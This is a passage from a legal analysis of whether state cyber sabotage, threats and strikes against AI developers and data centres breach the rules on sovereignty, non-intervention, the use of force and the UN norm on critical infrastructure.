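Milanovic's main contribution was to separate two ideas that lawyers had tended to treat as one. In the first, which he calls extortion, the acting state makes a demand and threatens harm if the other state refuses. It may then inflict the harm to increase the pressure. The victim can still choose, but refusing now has worse consequences. In the second, which he calls control, the acting state makes no demand and takes away the victim's ability to carry out its choice. For example, a foreign state that secretly changes the vote count in an election does not need to persuade or frighten anyone, and the victim's government may never find out.

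The extortion model is closer to the everyday meaning of coercion and to several national positions. The Netherlands defines coercion as compelling a state to take a course of action that it would not otherwise pursue voluntarily, and adds that the aim must be to change the state's behaviour. Switzerland defines it similarly. But the extortion model cannot explain why states regard tampering with an election as a clear intervention, or why the Court in *Nicaragua*, without relying on any demand, found that funding rebels was an intervention. Milanovic concludes that the law must also include coercion as control.

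Britain adopted the wider meaning of coercion in 2022. In a speech titled *International Law in Future Frontiers*, Suella Braverman, then attorney general, said that coercion includes forcing a state to act differently, but also depriving it of its "freedom of control" over matters that it may decide freely, even if nobody can identify a specific act that it was forced into. Australia, New Zealand and Canada have used comparable language. A commentary on Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, described the speech as an expanded interpretation of non-intervention. Britain has a particular reason to want a broader interpretation, because it does not recognise a separate rule of sovereignty that would cover hostile operations that are not coercive.

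The control model could make the rule very broad, because almost any harmful act abroad leaves another government less able to do something. States and scholars have two main ways of limiting it, by intent and by severity. Germany and New Zealand require intent, although New Zealand accepts that it may sometimes be inferred from an operation's effects. Australia's definition covers measures that either deprive a state of control or are intended to. On severity, Braverman said that lawyers must consider all the circumstances, including an operation's overall scale and effect. Milanovic thinks the question of intent is still unsettled for the control model, but he favours using both limits.

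Some writers want a broader rule. Articles of War's *Rethinking Coercion in Cyberspace* argues that coercion is increasingly outdated as a test for operations that spread disinformation or disrupt critical infrastructure. Garcia, in *Cyberattacks, Modern Sovereignty Violations, and the Disadvantage to Developing States*, wants non-intervention to cover economic harm, partly because poorer states have weaker defences. Either change would help a host state whose developer had lost a month of work. But these are proposals for reform, and when Milanovic reviewed national positions in 2023, he found no government that wanted to drop the coercion requirement.

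### Covert sabotage in the test cases

Case 2, in which the acting state covertly corrupts a training run, does not fit the extortion model because the acting state demands nothing. The developer may believe that its own methods failed, and the host state's government cannot give in to pressure it does not know about.

Sabotage fits the control model better. Suppose the host state has adopted a plan to lead the world in AI, and the acting state corrupts every major training run in the country for two years. The government can still announce targets and spend money, but the acting state determines whether the policy can succeed. The host state's ignorance of the sabotage does not defeat the claim. Milanovic argues that victims need not know about this kind of coercion, and most of the Tallinn experts also did not require the victim to know.

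One corrupted training run is a much weaker case. The developer can train again, and the government can still choose its policy even if the result arrives late. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and that both projects continued more slowly. Such a delay may be serious for the company without depriving the state of control. Kurosaki takes a stricter view and concludes that covertly manipulating training data falls outside even the British test, because the state remains free to choose its policy. He is probably right about a single private project, but his conclusion is harder to accept for a sustained campaign against a national programme, because a state has little freedom to choose a policy that a foreign state can always defeat.

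The declared purpose of American controls on chip exports to China is to hold back China's ability to develop and produce advanced chips, and they have had a substantial effect. Milanovic asks whether they amount to coercion as control and leaves the question open. If they do, a campaign of sabotage with the same purpose surely does too. If they do not, the implication for sabotage depends on why. If the reason is that their effects are too mild, a minor act of sabotage would not be coercive either. But if the reason is that a state is free to withhold its own goods, sabotage could still count as coercion, because it damages what another country already has. The Court's treatment of the embargo in *Nicaragua* is consistent with either explanation.

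The same considerations apply to the other test cases. In case 1, copying the weights leaves the host state and its developer free to continue as before, so it is almost certainly not an intervention. In case 3, the developer's service fails for 30 days. Braverman's examples of coercive operations include disrupting systems that support lending, saving and insurance across the economy, and shutting down hospital computers. If the outage disrupted banks or hospitals to that extent, and the acting state intended this, the host state would have a good claim under the British approach. It would not have a good claim if the 50 million users mostly lost a convenient assistant.

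Destroying 20,000 chips in case 4 makes a violation of sovereignty much easier to prove but adds less to a claim of intervention, because the damage is evidence of the operation's severity and does not show that the acting state meant to control a government's choices. In case 5, the acting state uses a missile, so the host state's main claim would be a breach of the prohibition of force. It could plausibly allege an intervention as well, since the Court considered coercion "particularly obvious" in an intervention that uses force.

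### Corn and Jensen on sabotaging China's AI development

The closest legal study of this subject is *"Attacking" Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, 2023), which examines whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development by cyber means. Gary Corn wrote it with Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, six years after he and Robert Taylor had argued that sovereignty is only a principle. Corn and Jensen also summarised their analysis in *Attacking Big Data*, a post on Articles of War, a blog run by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point.

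Their argument starts from China's announced goal of becoming the leading AI power by 2030 and its mass collection of data, which they regard as a real advantage. They argue that because AI systems depend on their training data, corrupting that data, which they call data poisoning, could slow China's progress without any use of force. They also point out that states have long used sabotage in peacetime. One of their examples is the Black Tom explosion of 1916, in which German agents destroyed war supplies in New York harbour before the United States entered the First World War. They say that they are not advocating such operations.

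They start with the prohibition of force and conclude that data poisoning is unlikely to breach it, so the United States would not need to claim self-defence. They then turn to non-intervention. In their view, whether the data is public or private may affect the reserved domain but has little bearing on coercion, which depends on the outcome the acting state intends rather than on the act of corrupting the data. The operation might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of "some protected prerogative". They would decide this case by case, considering where the data came from and how valuable it was to AI development at the time. They acknowledge that there is little or no state practice to go on.

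Corn and Jensen also ask whether China's own conduct could justify an American response. They consider it extremely unlikely that developing AI amounts to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defence. In most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either, so it would not entitle the United States to take countermeasures on that ground. This analysis weighs against Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a bid for superintelligence can count as an act of war. But Corn and Jensen were writing about China's AI research as a whole, and a project on the verge of superintelligence might present a stronger case for a response.

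They set those justifications aside and argue instead that some sabotage needs no justification. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, and compare it to espionage in this respect. They conclude that carefully designed operations could impede China's AI development without amounting to force or coercive intervention, and that international law would not otherwise prohibit such operations.

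That last step depends on how one interprets sovereignty. It follows easily from the position that Corn and Taylor took in 2017. Under the African Union's position, any unauthorised access to computers in China would be unlawful. States that require harmful effects would disagree among themselves about data poisoning, just as the Tallinn experts disagreed about operations that alter data without stopping a system. Corn and Jensen's conclusion could therefore hold under some versions of the majority view, but only for operations with very limited effects, not for those that destroyed equipment.

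Comparing sabotage with espionage does not help much. States that treat sovereignty as a rule can accept that espionage is not unlawful in itself and still condemn sabotage, because sabotage, unlike copying a file, damages a system.

The purpose of these operations is also in tension with the claim that they are not coercive. China's AI ambitions are a declared national policy, so its reserved domain is much easier to establish than in the five test cases. Corn and Jensen treat intent as decisive, and the operations they discuss are meant to stop China from overtaking the United States. A minor operation against one data set might affect China's choices too little to count as coercion, but it would also do little to keep the United States ahead. The more an operation contributed to that goal, the more it would look like an attempt to deprive China of control over its own policy.

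Others doubt that data poisoning can be precise. Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (2026) that civilian and military systems often share and reuse data. Corruption aimed at one system can therefore spread to others, such as medical or humanitarian ones, and may be impossible to remove completely. An operation that starts below every legal threshold may later cross one as its effects spread.

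White agrees that existing law deals poorly with data poisoning in peacetime, but he sees this as a gap in the law, not as permission. He suggests relying on the Martens Clause, a provision from the law of war that says basic humanitarian principles still protect people when no specific rule covers their situation. Most lawyers apply the clause only in armed conflict, and White accepts that extending it to peacetime would not produce detailed rules.

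Kurosaki objects that the United States, as the leading AI power, has the most to lose if sabotage below these thresholds is lawful. If it claims the legal freedom to sabotage Chinese developers, China can claim the same freedom against American ones, and the United States would then have no basis for countermeasures.

### Open threats of sabotage

Corn and Jensen's operations could be covert, but MAIM can deter a government only if that government knows about the threat. MIRI describes MAIM as a proposal for states to limit their own AI development and use the threat of sabotage to coerce rivals into doing the same. It also quotes the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that the threat of an attack gives states leverage to demand transparency, such as inspections.

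Milanovic's extortion model closely fits a case in which the acting state demands that the host state restrain its companies or admit inspectors, and threatens sabotage if the host refuses. The developer's private ownership then does little to help the acting state, because the demand is addressed to the host government, and whether to regulate a company or admit foreign inspectors is that government's decision.

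The threat can also amount to coercion as control if the acting state regularly carries it out. A host state whose large training projects always fail has lost the option of hosting them, whatever it decides. A threat that is never carried out is harder to describe as control, so the extortion model is the stronger basis for a claim.

Milanovic argues that the threat is enough to break the rule before anyone is harmed, even if the acting state is bluffing or the host state refuses to give in, because the rule prohibits the pressure on the host state's decision. Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, likewise rejected a requirement that coercion succeed, pointing out that it would disadvantage states with strong defences. The European Commission's proposed regulation against economic coercion also covered credible threats of serious harm.

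Milanovic sets out three possible thresholds for the kind of threatened harm that counts as coercive. The narrowest covers force and a few other acts that states have agreed to treat as coercive, such as support for rebels. It would include a threatened missile strike, which the prohibition on threats of force covers anyway, but probably not a threat to corrupt a training run. The second covers threats to commit any internationally wrongful act against the host state. Most states that treat sovereignty as a rule would then count a threat to disable a data centre as coercive. The third, which Milanovic prefers, depends on how severe the threatened harm is, even if the act would otherwise be lawful. Britain, which recognises no rule of sovereignty, could then still regard a threat to disable a country's main AI cluster as coercive.

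The third threshold has an odd consequence for deterrence. A state that secretly corrupts one training run may not commit an intervention, while a state that openly threatens to corrupt every large run may commit one before it acts on the threat. Domestic law treats blackmail similarly. It may be lawful to reveal a secret or to ask for money, but threatening to reveal the secret unless the victim pays is often a crime.

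A state that explains in advance how it would escalate, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, also gives the host state proof of the demand and the intent behind it. A government could try to avoid providing that proof by saying only that it regards certain projects as dangerous and reserves its right to respond. Such a statement would be weaker evidence, but it might still be enough to establish the demand and intent. Milanovic notes that Russia denied threatening Ukraine until the invasion of February 2022, although its demands and the troops on the border made the threat clear.

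MIRI points out that a state may have to demand inspections to find out whether a rival has crossed the line, so it cannot always wait for proof before making its threat. MIRI suggests that the state might have to threaten other assets instead, including some that have nothing to do with AI. This would weaken its legal position, because under the extortion model a threat can be coercive even if the threatened harm has no connection to the demand. A threat against a port or a power station would be at least as coercive as one against the data centre.

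A state's good intentions do not exempt it from the prohibition on intervention. The UN General Assembly's 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, which the ICJ treats as reflecting customary law, prohibits intervention "for any reason whatever". A state that sincerely feared a catastrophe would therefore have to show either that the host state was not legally free to permit the project or that a general defence, such as countermeasures, necessity or self-defence, excused its conduct.

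The first of these arguments is stronger in the case of Iran, whose nuclear programme Hendrycks and Khoja use as a precedent. By joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran agreed not to build nuclear weapons and to allow inspections. On Milanovic's reading, pressure confined to making Iran keep those promises would not be an intervention, although sabotage could still breach other rules. States have made no comparable promises about training AI models, so a demand that a government stop its developers still concerns a matter it may decide freely.

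## When a cyber operation against a data centre is a use of force

If sabotage of a data centre counts as force under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, the breach is graver and the acting state has fewer ways to justify it. The Netherlands and Norway, for example, consider force lawful only with the host state's consent, with Security Council authorisation, or in self-defence against an armed attack. If the sabotage does not amount to force, the acting state could also try to rely on countermeasures or necessity.

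The UN Charter does not define force. According to CCDCOE's *Use of force*, the term covers armed force and operations comparable to it in scale and effects. The Charter's drafters rejected a wider prohibition in 1945, so sanctions and embargoes are not uses of force, however much they cost. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ held that the prohibition applies to any use of force, "regardless of the weapons employed". Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, found no state that denies a cyber operation can breach the prohibition.

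### Scale and effects

The usual test comes from paragraph 195 of the *Nicaragua* judgment. The ICJ held that a state commits an armed attack by sending irregular fighters across a border when the operation, "because of its scale and effects", would have been an armed attack rather than "a mere frontier incident" if regular forces had carried it out.

The Tallinn Manual adapts this test to cyber operations. Rule 68 repeats the prohibition in Article 2(4). Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be a use of force. Scale is quantitative and effects are qualitative. The African Union counts an attack's duration and the nature and location of its targets as scale, and the extent of the damage as effects.

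The Court had used the test only to identify armed attacks, the gravest uses of force. The experts reasoned that it could also identify lesser uses, since every armed attack is a use of force. Many governments have adopted this approach, as has NATO in its cyber doctrine. A cyber operation that breaks something is easy to compare with a conventional one, but an operation that only stops computers has no obvious conventional counterpart. The experts concluded from *Nicaragua* that force need not directly cause physical harm, because the Court had treated arming and training the contras as force even though the United States did not directly cause the resulting damage. But they found too little state practice to say which apparently harmless operations qualify.

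The experts therefore listed factors that governments would probably consider, based on an article Schmitt published in the late 1990s. The main ones are severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, measurability of effects, military character, state involvement and presumptive legitimacy. They also mentioned the political environment, the likelihood that military force will follow, the attacker's identity and record, and the nature of the target.

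These factors predict how states will judge an operation, but they are not legal criteria, as the Dutch government has said expressly. Severity is the only factor that can settle the question by itself. Schmitt and Pakkam think that a highly invasive operation would probably not count as force if it caused only inconvenience, while one that crippled a national economy might. Denmark considers the eight main factors useful but notes, in its position on the Cyber Policy Portal, that few states have endorsed them. Other states choose their own factors. Germany includes how well organised and coordinated the operation was, and the United States includes the attacker's intent. Two governments could therefore apply the same test to the same operation and disagree.

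### Destroyed chips

The table applies the eight main factors to case 3, where the cluster is down for 30 days, and case 4, where 20,000 chips are destroyed.

| Factor | Meaning | Case 3: outage | Case 4: destroyed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Seriousness of the harm | No physical damage; a month of training and service lost | A fifth of the site's chips lost; no injuries |
| Immediacy | Speed with which the effects appear | Immediate | Immediate once the equipment fails |
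| Directness | Closeness of the link between operation and harm | Direct for the developer, less so for its users' businesses | Direct |
| Invasiveness | Depth of the intrusion into protected systems | High | High |
| Measurability | Ease of identifying and counting the effects | Easy for downtime, hard for wider economic loss | Easy |
| Military character | Connection with military operations | Low, unless the armed forces carry it out | Low, unless the armed forces carry it out |
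| State involvement | Extent of the acting state's role | Complete | Complete |
| Presumptive legitimacy | Whether the law generally permits this kind of act | Low, though economic pressure is generally lawful | Very low |

Case 4 is severe enough to be a use of force. A missile strike that destroyed 20,000 chips in an empty building would clearly be a use of force, and the United States says that a cyber operation with the same physical consequences should be treated the same way. The Tallinn experts set a lower threshold, agreeing that any cyber operation that damages objects qualifies, according to a passage quoted by SecurityWeek. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the developer would lose $600 million of hardware, so case 4 should also meet the standard of governments that require "significant" or "substantial" damage.

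There are two reasons for caution. Some acts with physical effects are not regarded as breaches of Article 2(4), as Erin Pobjie points out in *Anomalous Examples of ‘Use of Force’ and Non-‘Use of Force’*, a chapter of *Prohibited Force*. Governments are also reluctant to call an operation a use of force. The United States did not publicly do so after the attack on Sony Pictures, although the studio lost most of its computers. The host state in case 4 would have a strong legal argument but might choose not to make it.

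Case 3 looks much like case 4 on most of the factors. The main difference is severity, and the host state will find it harder to show that case 3 is as severe because much of the harm is difficult to measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) explains that the easier the consequences are to identify and quantify, the more readily others will accept that a state's interests have suffered. In case 3, the developer's loss is easy to count but falls on one company. The losses of its 50 million users might matter more to the country, but they are spread across the economy and difficult to trace.

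### Whether an outage alone can be force

CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* analyses a similar outage, in which a foreign intelligence service cuts off electricity to tens of thousands of households, many of them for days. Technicians have to restart the network by hand and the government sends generators, but there is no physical damage or injury. *Scenario 03* finds it doubtful that this is a use of force under current law. The outage in case 3 lasts longer, but most people need electricity more than they need an AI model. The power company was also state-owned and officially designated as critical infrastructure, so the host state in case 3 has a weaker argument that the outage was a use of force.

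Several governments are more willing to treat such an operation as force:

- Norway is the most specific. It says that digital sabotage of public or private power and telecommunications networks may be force if it severely disrupts the functioning of the state. So may sabotage of the financial system that causes widespread economic effects and destabilisation.
- Ireland would include significant impairment of the functionality of critical infrastructure.
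- The Netherlands does not rule out treating a "very serious financial or economic impact" as force. Denmark takes a similar view of significant economic damage from a malfunctioning financial system.
- France does not rule out force without physical effects. It would consider who carried out the operation, how deeply they intruded, what they targeted and what effects they caused or intended.

Other states are more doubtful that a cyber operation without physical effects can be a use of force. Italy calls it controversial to include operations that merely cause loss of functionality, although it sees an argument for including those that interrupt essential services. Israel includes operations expected to cause physical damage, injury or death, but leaves room to examine other effects as practice develops. Brazil considers the law unclear on attacks without direct physical effects and wants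 states to clarify it together. American statements focus on physical consequences.

Scholars are divided too. In *Elements of use of force*, another chapter of her book, Pobjie finds nothing in the text of Article 2(4) that limits it to physical harm, but she thinks economic or psychological effects alone are unlikely to make an act a use of force. According to the opinion article in The National, financial damage, however great, can never justify a military response.

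Estimates of state support for treating severe economic harm as a use of force depend on how one reads states' positions. ComplexDiscovery reports that many NATO members would take such harm into account, while Schmitt and Pakkam found that only a handful of states had addressed the issue directly. Both may be right, because a government can list economic harm as a relevant consideration without deciding whether it would be enough to make an operation a use of force.

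Ireland and Finland both appeal to the Charter's object and purpose. Ireland argues that Article 2(4) should cover cyber operations even if they lack a physical element, because the drafters could not have foreseen such a heavily digitised world. Finland stresses that the Charter is meant to prevent armed escalation, and says that the treatment of economic collapse needs further thought. Both concerns are realistic for AI. Under a narrow definition, a state could shut down services that another country depends on without this counting as a use of force, while a broad definition would make it easier to justify missile strikes in response to a software fault.

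State practice so far favours the narrow definition. Lim writes in *Force by Other Means* that the NotPetya malware of 2017 caused more than $10 billion in damage, and argues that it met the scale-and-effects test. Yet Brazil wrote in 2021 that no state was generally understood to have claimed that a cyberattack violated the prohibition of force.

Case 3 is probably not a use of force even under most of the broader positions. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the 3 million lost chip-days are worth $144 million, which is a serious loss for a company but a small one for a large economy. The host state would need evidence that the outage had stopped something more important, such as payments, hospital care or the work of ministries. Ireland's test would also require the cluster to be critical infrastructure.

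Case 1 is not force, since copying the weights damages nothing. Case 2 is usually even further from the threshold than case 3, because the developer may not notice the harm for months. That would change if the acting state expected the corrupted model to cause physical damage. Australia counts indirect consequences that a state could reasonably expect, and Israel gives the example of reprogramming a railway's controls so that trains collide. Corrupting a model to cause such a collision could therefore be force, even if the training cluster was not damaged. Case 5, the missile strike, is force on any view.

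States at the UN failed to agree on the general test in July 2025. A draft of a working group's final report contained a sentence almost identical to Tallinn Rule 69. The EU, Britain, Australia, South Korea and others supported the sentence, but it was removed after Russia, Cuba, Iran and others objected, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. The final text, published in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), restates Article 2(4) without defining force. It adds that conduct below the threshold may still violate sovereignty or the rule against intervention.

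The deletion shows that states could not agree on the wording. It is weaker evidence that the objectors reject a test based on effects. In 2020, Iran's armed forces had defined force in terms of widespread and grave material damage. Elsewhere in the negotiations, Iran, Cuba and China worried that the report might appear to legitimise force in cyberspace. The sentence would not have decided case 3 anyway, because it did not specify which non-physical effects are comparable to those of conventional force.

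### Stuxnet

The leading precedent for case 4 is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and came to light in 2010. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. According to an account in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook, the last in a series of attacks temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law* (2025) reports that Stuxnet destroyed more than 1,000 centrifuges and set Iran's nuclear programme back a year.

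The Tallinn experts unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force, Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013), but they disagreed on whether its effects were severe enough to make it an armed attack. Fidler (2013) saw a plausible argument that it was an act of force, an armed attack and an act of aggression. He emphasised that its makers designed it to cause physical damage and that it reportedly damaged specific equipment at one site.

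No state has formally called Stuxnet a use of force. Iran had reasons to play down the damage, and neither suspected attacker has officially accepted responsibility, so this silence does not show that governments considered the operation lawful. But it does make Stuxnet poor evidence of *opinio juris*, which limits its value as a precedent, although the incident is still good evidence of what experts think the law is.

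Stuxnet and case 4 are both covert operations that put about a fifth of the main equipment at one site out of action, without reported injuries, to slow a programme that the acting state fears. As with sovereignty, the developer's private ownership makes little legal difference. In its 2020 declaration, Iran says that the prohibition protects vital national infrastructure "whether owned by the public or private sector", and Norway's examples include private power networks.

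Ownership could still influence how other governments react. Natanz belonged to the Iranian state and was central to a national programme with possible military uses. The developer's cluster is commercial, and the host state does not direct its research. If the damage were slight, governments might be more willing to treat an attack on the cluster as a crime against a company. However, the cluster serves 50 million people, and Natanz had no comparable group of users.

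The diplomatic background also differs, because the UN Security Council demanded in 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment and has made no similar demand about training AI models. The 2006 demand did not authorise anyone to sabotage the plant, but it gave the attackers a political argument that a state attacking an AI developer would not have.

### Force and armed attack

In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ distinguished armed attacks, the "most grave forms of the use of force", from less grave forms. An armed attack gives rise to the right of self-defence. After a lesser use of force, the host state can protest, impose sanctions, take countermeasures that do not involve force, or turn to the Security Council. Most states that have addressed the issue accept the distinction. They tend to assess both thresholds by scale and effects, but require more serious consequences for an armed attack.

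The United States does not recognise a gap between a use of force and an armed attack. In its view, the right of self-defense potentially applies against any illegal use of force, although the response must still be necessary and proportionate. Schmitt and Pakkam call this position an outlier. ComplexDiscovery reports that Visek, then acting legal adviser at the State Department, acknowledged in a 2024 lecture that many other states distinguish between the two.

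Under the American view, the United States would commit an armed attack if it destroyed 20,000 chips in another country, and the host state could cite that view to justify a military response. The majority view gives states more room to carry out a destructive operation without starting a war.

Under the majority view, it is uncertain whether case 4 is an armed attack. The Tallinn experts disagreed about Stuxnet and would probably disagree about this case too. France says a use of force may fall short of an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible, and Finland requires death, injury or "substantial material damage". The host state can argue that the chips are valuable and cannot be repaired. The acting state can reply that nobody was hurt, most of the cluster still works and the developer can buy replacements.

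Case 3 would normally be even further below the threshold. But a minority of the Tallinn experts thought that an operation against critical infrastructure could be an armed attack if its effects were severe, even if it destroyed nothing. Singapore has taken a similar position on a sustained and long-term outage of its critical infrastructure. France would also count an operation that caused considerable economic damage as an armed attack, for example if critical infrastructure failed and whole sectors of national activity were paralysed. The Netherlands cautions that there is no international consensus on whether attacks with only non-material consequences qualify.

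The legal scholars Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó suggest a stricter version of the minority view, with two conditions for an attack that causes no immediate physical harm. First, the attack would have to prevent a state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period, or be clearly aimed at doing so. Second, its effects would have to be hard to reverse. Case 3 fails the first condition because the government continues to function. It probably also fails the second because the developer can restore the cluster by reinstalling software.

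The Tallinn experts agreed that related incidents by the same attacker may together amount to an armed attack, and France, Singapore and NATO have taken similar positions. If the acting state destroyed chips at ten data centres over a year, the host state could argue that the whole campaign was an armed attack, even if no single operation was grave enough to be one. The article in The National objects that no court has endorsed this approach and that it would give states a pretext for retaliation. The risk is particularly relevant to MAIM because a state trying to hold back a rival's AI development would probably need to repeat its sabotage.

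### Threats to attack data centres

Article 2(4) also prohibits threats of force. In its 1996 opinion, the ICJ held that if a particular use of force would be unlawful, a declared readiness to use it is unlawful too. A state may therefore warn that it will defend itself against an armed attack, but it may not threaten an illegal strike to extract a concession. The Court applied the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence, holding that the legality of a deterrence policy depends on the kind of force envisaged, including whether using that force in self-defence would necessarily breach the requirements of necessity and proportionality.

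Finland says that threatening a cyberattack comparable to a use of force could violate Article 2(4) if the threat is sufficiently precise and directed against another state. Japan says a threat of force is generally an indication that a state will use force unless others accept its arguments or demands.

In October, PressTV's *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) reported an Iranian warning that further American aggression could put data centres and AI facilities in the region at risk. Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) reports that on 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened US-linked data centres in the Middle East if the United States ordered new strikes on Iran. "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers," he told CNN, as quoted in Landymore's *Local Americans Beg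 Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (2026). Landymore adds that Iran had already struck other data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

Rezaei's threat is fairly precise, since he named a type of target, a region and a condition. Its lawfulness depends mainly on whether Iran could lawfully carry it out. A new American attack might give Iran a right of self-defence against the United States, but many of the American companies' data centres are in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so Iran would also have to justify using force on those states' territory. Rezaei said the attacks could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" and affect every American family's wealth. Inflicting economic harm is hard to reconcile with the requirement that defensive force be necessary to stop or repel an attack.

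American ownership would not in itself turn a strike on one of these sites into an attack on the United States. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ held that an attack on the tanker *Texaco Caribbean*, whoever owned it, was not in itself equivalent to an attack on the United States, because the ship did not fly the American flag. A data centre's location is a reasonable equivalent of a ship's flag, so the host state would have the clearest claim under Article 2(4), both for the threat and for any strike that followed.

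The same rule applies to threats meant to deter dangerous AI projects. A threat to destroy any foreign cluster used for an intelligence recursion would be unlawful unless the destruction itself could be justified, most likely as self-defence. A threat to disable the cluster for 30 days would be a threat of force only if the outage would be a use of force, which is doubtful. A threat to corrupt a training run would normally fall outside Article 2(4), although it could still be a coercive intervention. A state that announced its escalation plans, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, could therefore breach Article 2(4) as soon as it threatened to destroy equipment.

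## What the UN norm on critical infrastructure says and how far it binds

Sovereignty, non-intervention and the prohibition of force protect a data centre in much the same way as any other building. Under norm 13(f), which applies specifically to critical infrastructure, states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches their international obligations and damages such infrastructure or impairs its services to the public. The norm is voluntary, and read literally it covers only operations that are already unlawful. A host state therefore would not rule out all sabotage of its AI developers simply by designating them as critical infrastructure.

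### How states agreed on the norm

The UN General Assembly began discussing the security of information technology in the late 1990s and left much of the detailed work to small groups of governmental experts. In *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, a chapter of UNIDIR's *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, Kastelic (2026) considers the negotiations of 2014 and 2015 the most influential. The experts in those negotiations agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including norm 13(f), which is named for its place in their report. In December 2015 the General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote and called on all UN members to be guided by it.

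The next expert group failed to reach consensus in 2017. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, one reason was that its members disagreed about how international law applies in cyberspace. A sixth group, with experts from 25 states including China, Russia and the United States, explained each norm in more detail. Its text, the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), is the best guide to what norm 13(f) means.

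Two working groups open to every UN member also reaffirmed the norms. The second met from 2021 to July 2025 and ended with the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which states adopted by consensus. Kastelic counts more than 800 statements on norms over the group's 11 sessions. Most states that spoke wanted to put the existing norms into practice, while Russia, Cuba, Iran and a few others pressed for new norms or a binding treaty. No state explicitly opposed the 11 norms, though Cuba and Iran questioned their legitimacy, arguing that too few states had negotiated them.

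### The wording of norm 13(f)

The norm is a single sentence about what a state "should not" do, which is the language of a recommendation. It covers operations by a state's own agencies and operations by others, such as a criminal gang, that the state knowingly supports. It applies to "ICT activity", the UN's term for the use of information and communications technologies, so it does not cover missiles. The strike in case 5 would breach the prohibition of force but not norm 13(f).

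The norm covers an operation that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure". Case 4 fits these words if the host state has designated the site as critical infrastructure, because the acting state deliberately destroys 20,000 chips. This part of the norm does not mention the public, so the host state would not have to show that anyone lost a service.

The norm also covers operations that "otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure". This includes loss of functionality without physical damage. The Tallinn Manual's experts could not fully agree on how to treat such losses when they discussed sovereignty. The norm's grammar leaves it unclear whether the impairment, like the damage, must be intentional. That would matter if a state meant only to corrupt a training run but accidentally took the current model offline.

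The impairment must affect the infrastructure's ability "to provide services to the public". Case 3 meets this condition because 50 million users lose their service for 30 days. It should not matter that some of them pay, since the 2021 experts listed telecommunications and "commercial and financial services" among their examples of critical sectors. It would be harder to argue that a cluster used only for training meets the condition, because an unfinished model does not yet serve anyone.

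Case 2 has the same problem. The corrupted training run leaves the hardware intact, and the public can still use the current model. The more natural reading is that the infrastructure still works and only its product is defective, though the host state could call the spoiled model damage to infrastructure. Copying the weights in case 1 neither damages nor impairs anything. So even if the site is critical infrastructure, only cases 3 and 4 clearly have the effects the norm describes.

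The norm does not define critical infrastructure, and the 2021 experts left each state to decide which of its facilities qualify. Besides the sectors already mentioned, their examples include energy, water and sanitation, education, transport and elections, as well as technical infrastructure that keeps the internet running across several countries. They added that states may designate other sectors as critical and that the list does not condone attacks on sectors it omits.

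### Why the norm forbids nothing new on a literal reading

The most important words for an acting state are "contrary to its obligations under international law", which limit the norm to conduct that another rule already forbids. A host state must therefore show that an operation was unlawful before its effect on critical infrastructure becomes relevant, and designating the site as critical infrastructure does not help to show this. The 2021 experts confirmed this reading, writing that norms are not meant to restrict action otherwise consistent with international law, and the whole UN membership repeated the point in 2025.

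Any disagreement about the underlying law therefore carries over to the norm. Germany and Britain have both accepted norm 13(f), but they could disagree about whether causing the outage in case 3 goes against it. Germany would probably regard the outage as a violation of sovereignty, so it could also cite the norm. Britain recognises no rule against violating sovereignty, so it would first have to show coercion or force.

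The norm is less clear about sabotage that would normally be unlawful but for which the acting state has a valid defence. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of general international law, explained in 2001 that a defence such as necessity justifies or excuses a breach but does not cancel the obligation. A host state could therefore argue that the sabotage was still "contrary to" an obligation. The acting state could reply that justified conduct is consistent with international law, and that the experts did not mean to restrict it. The acting state has the better argument, so norm 13(f) would probably not restrict a state whose defence succeeded.

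There is also a simpler and broader reading. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm F* quotes the norm in full but gives it the heading "Do not damage critical infrastructure". The main argument for this reading is that states would hardly have spent years negotiating and reaffirming a norm that added nothing to their legal obligations. The 2021 experts also asked states to ensure that their operations comply with both the norm and their legal obligations, and it would be odd to mention the two separately if they were identical.

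But political texts often restate existing duties, which can be useful. According to the 2025 report, norms offer more specific guidance on responsible behaviour and help other states assess a government's conduct. If the drafters had wanted to protect critical infrastructure from every harmful operation, they could have left out the reference to international law. The literal reading is therefore stronger.

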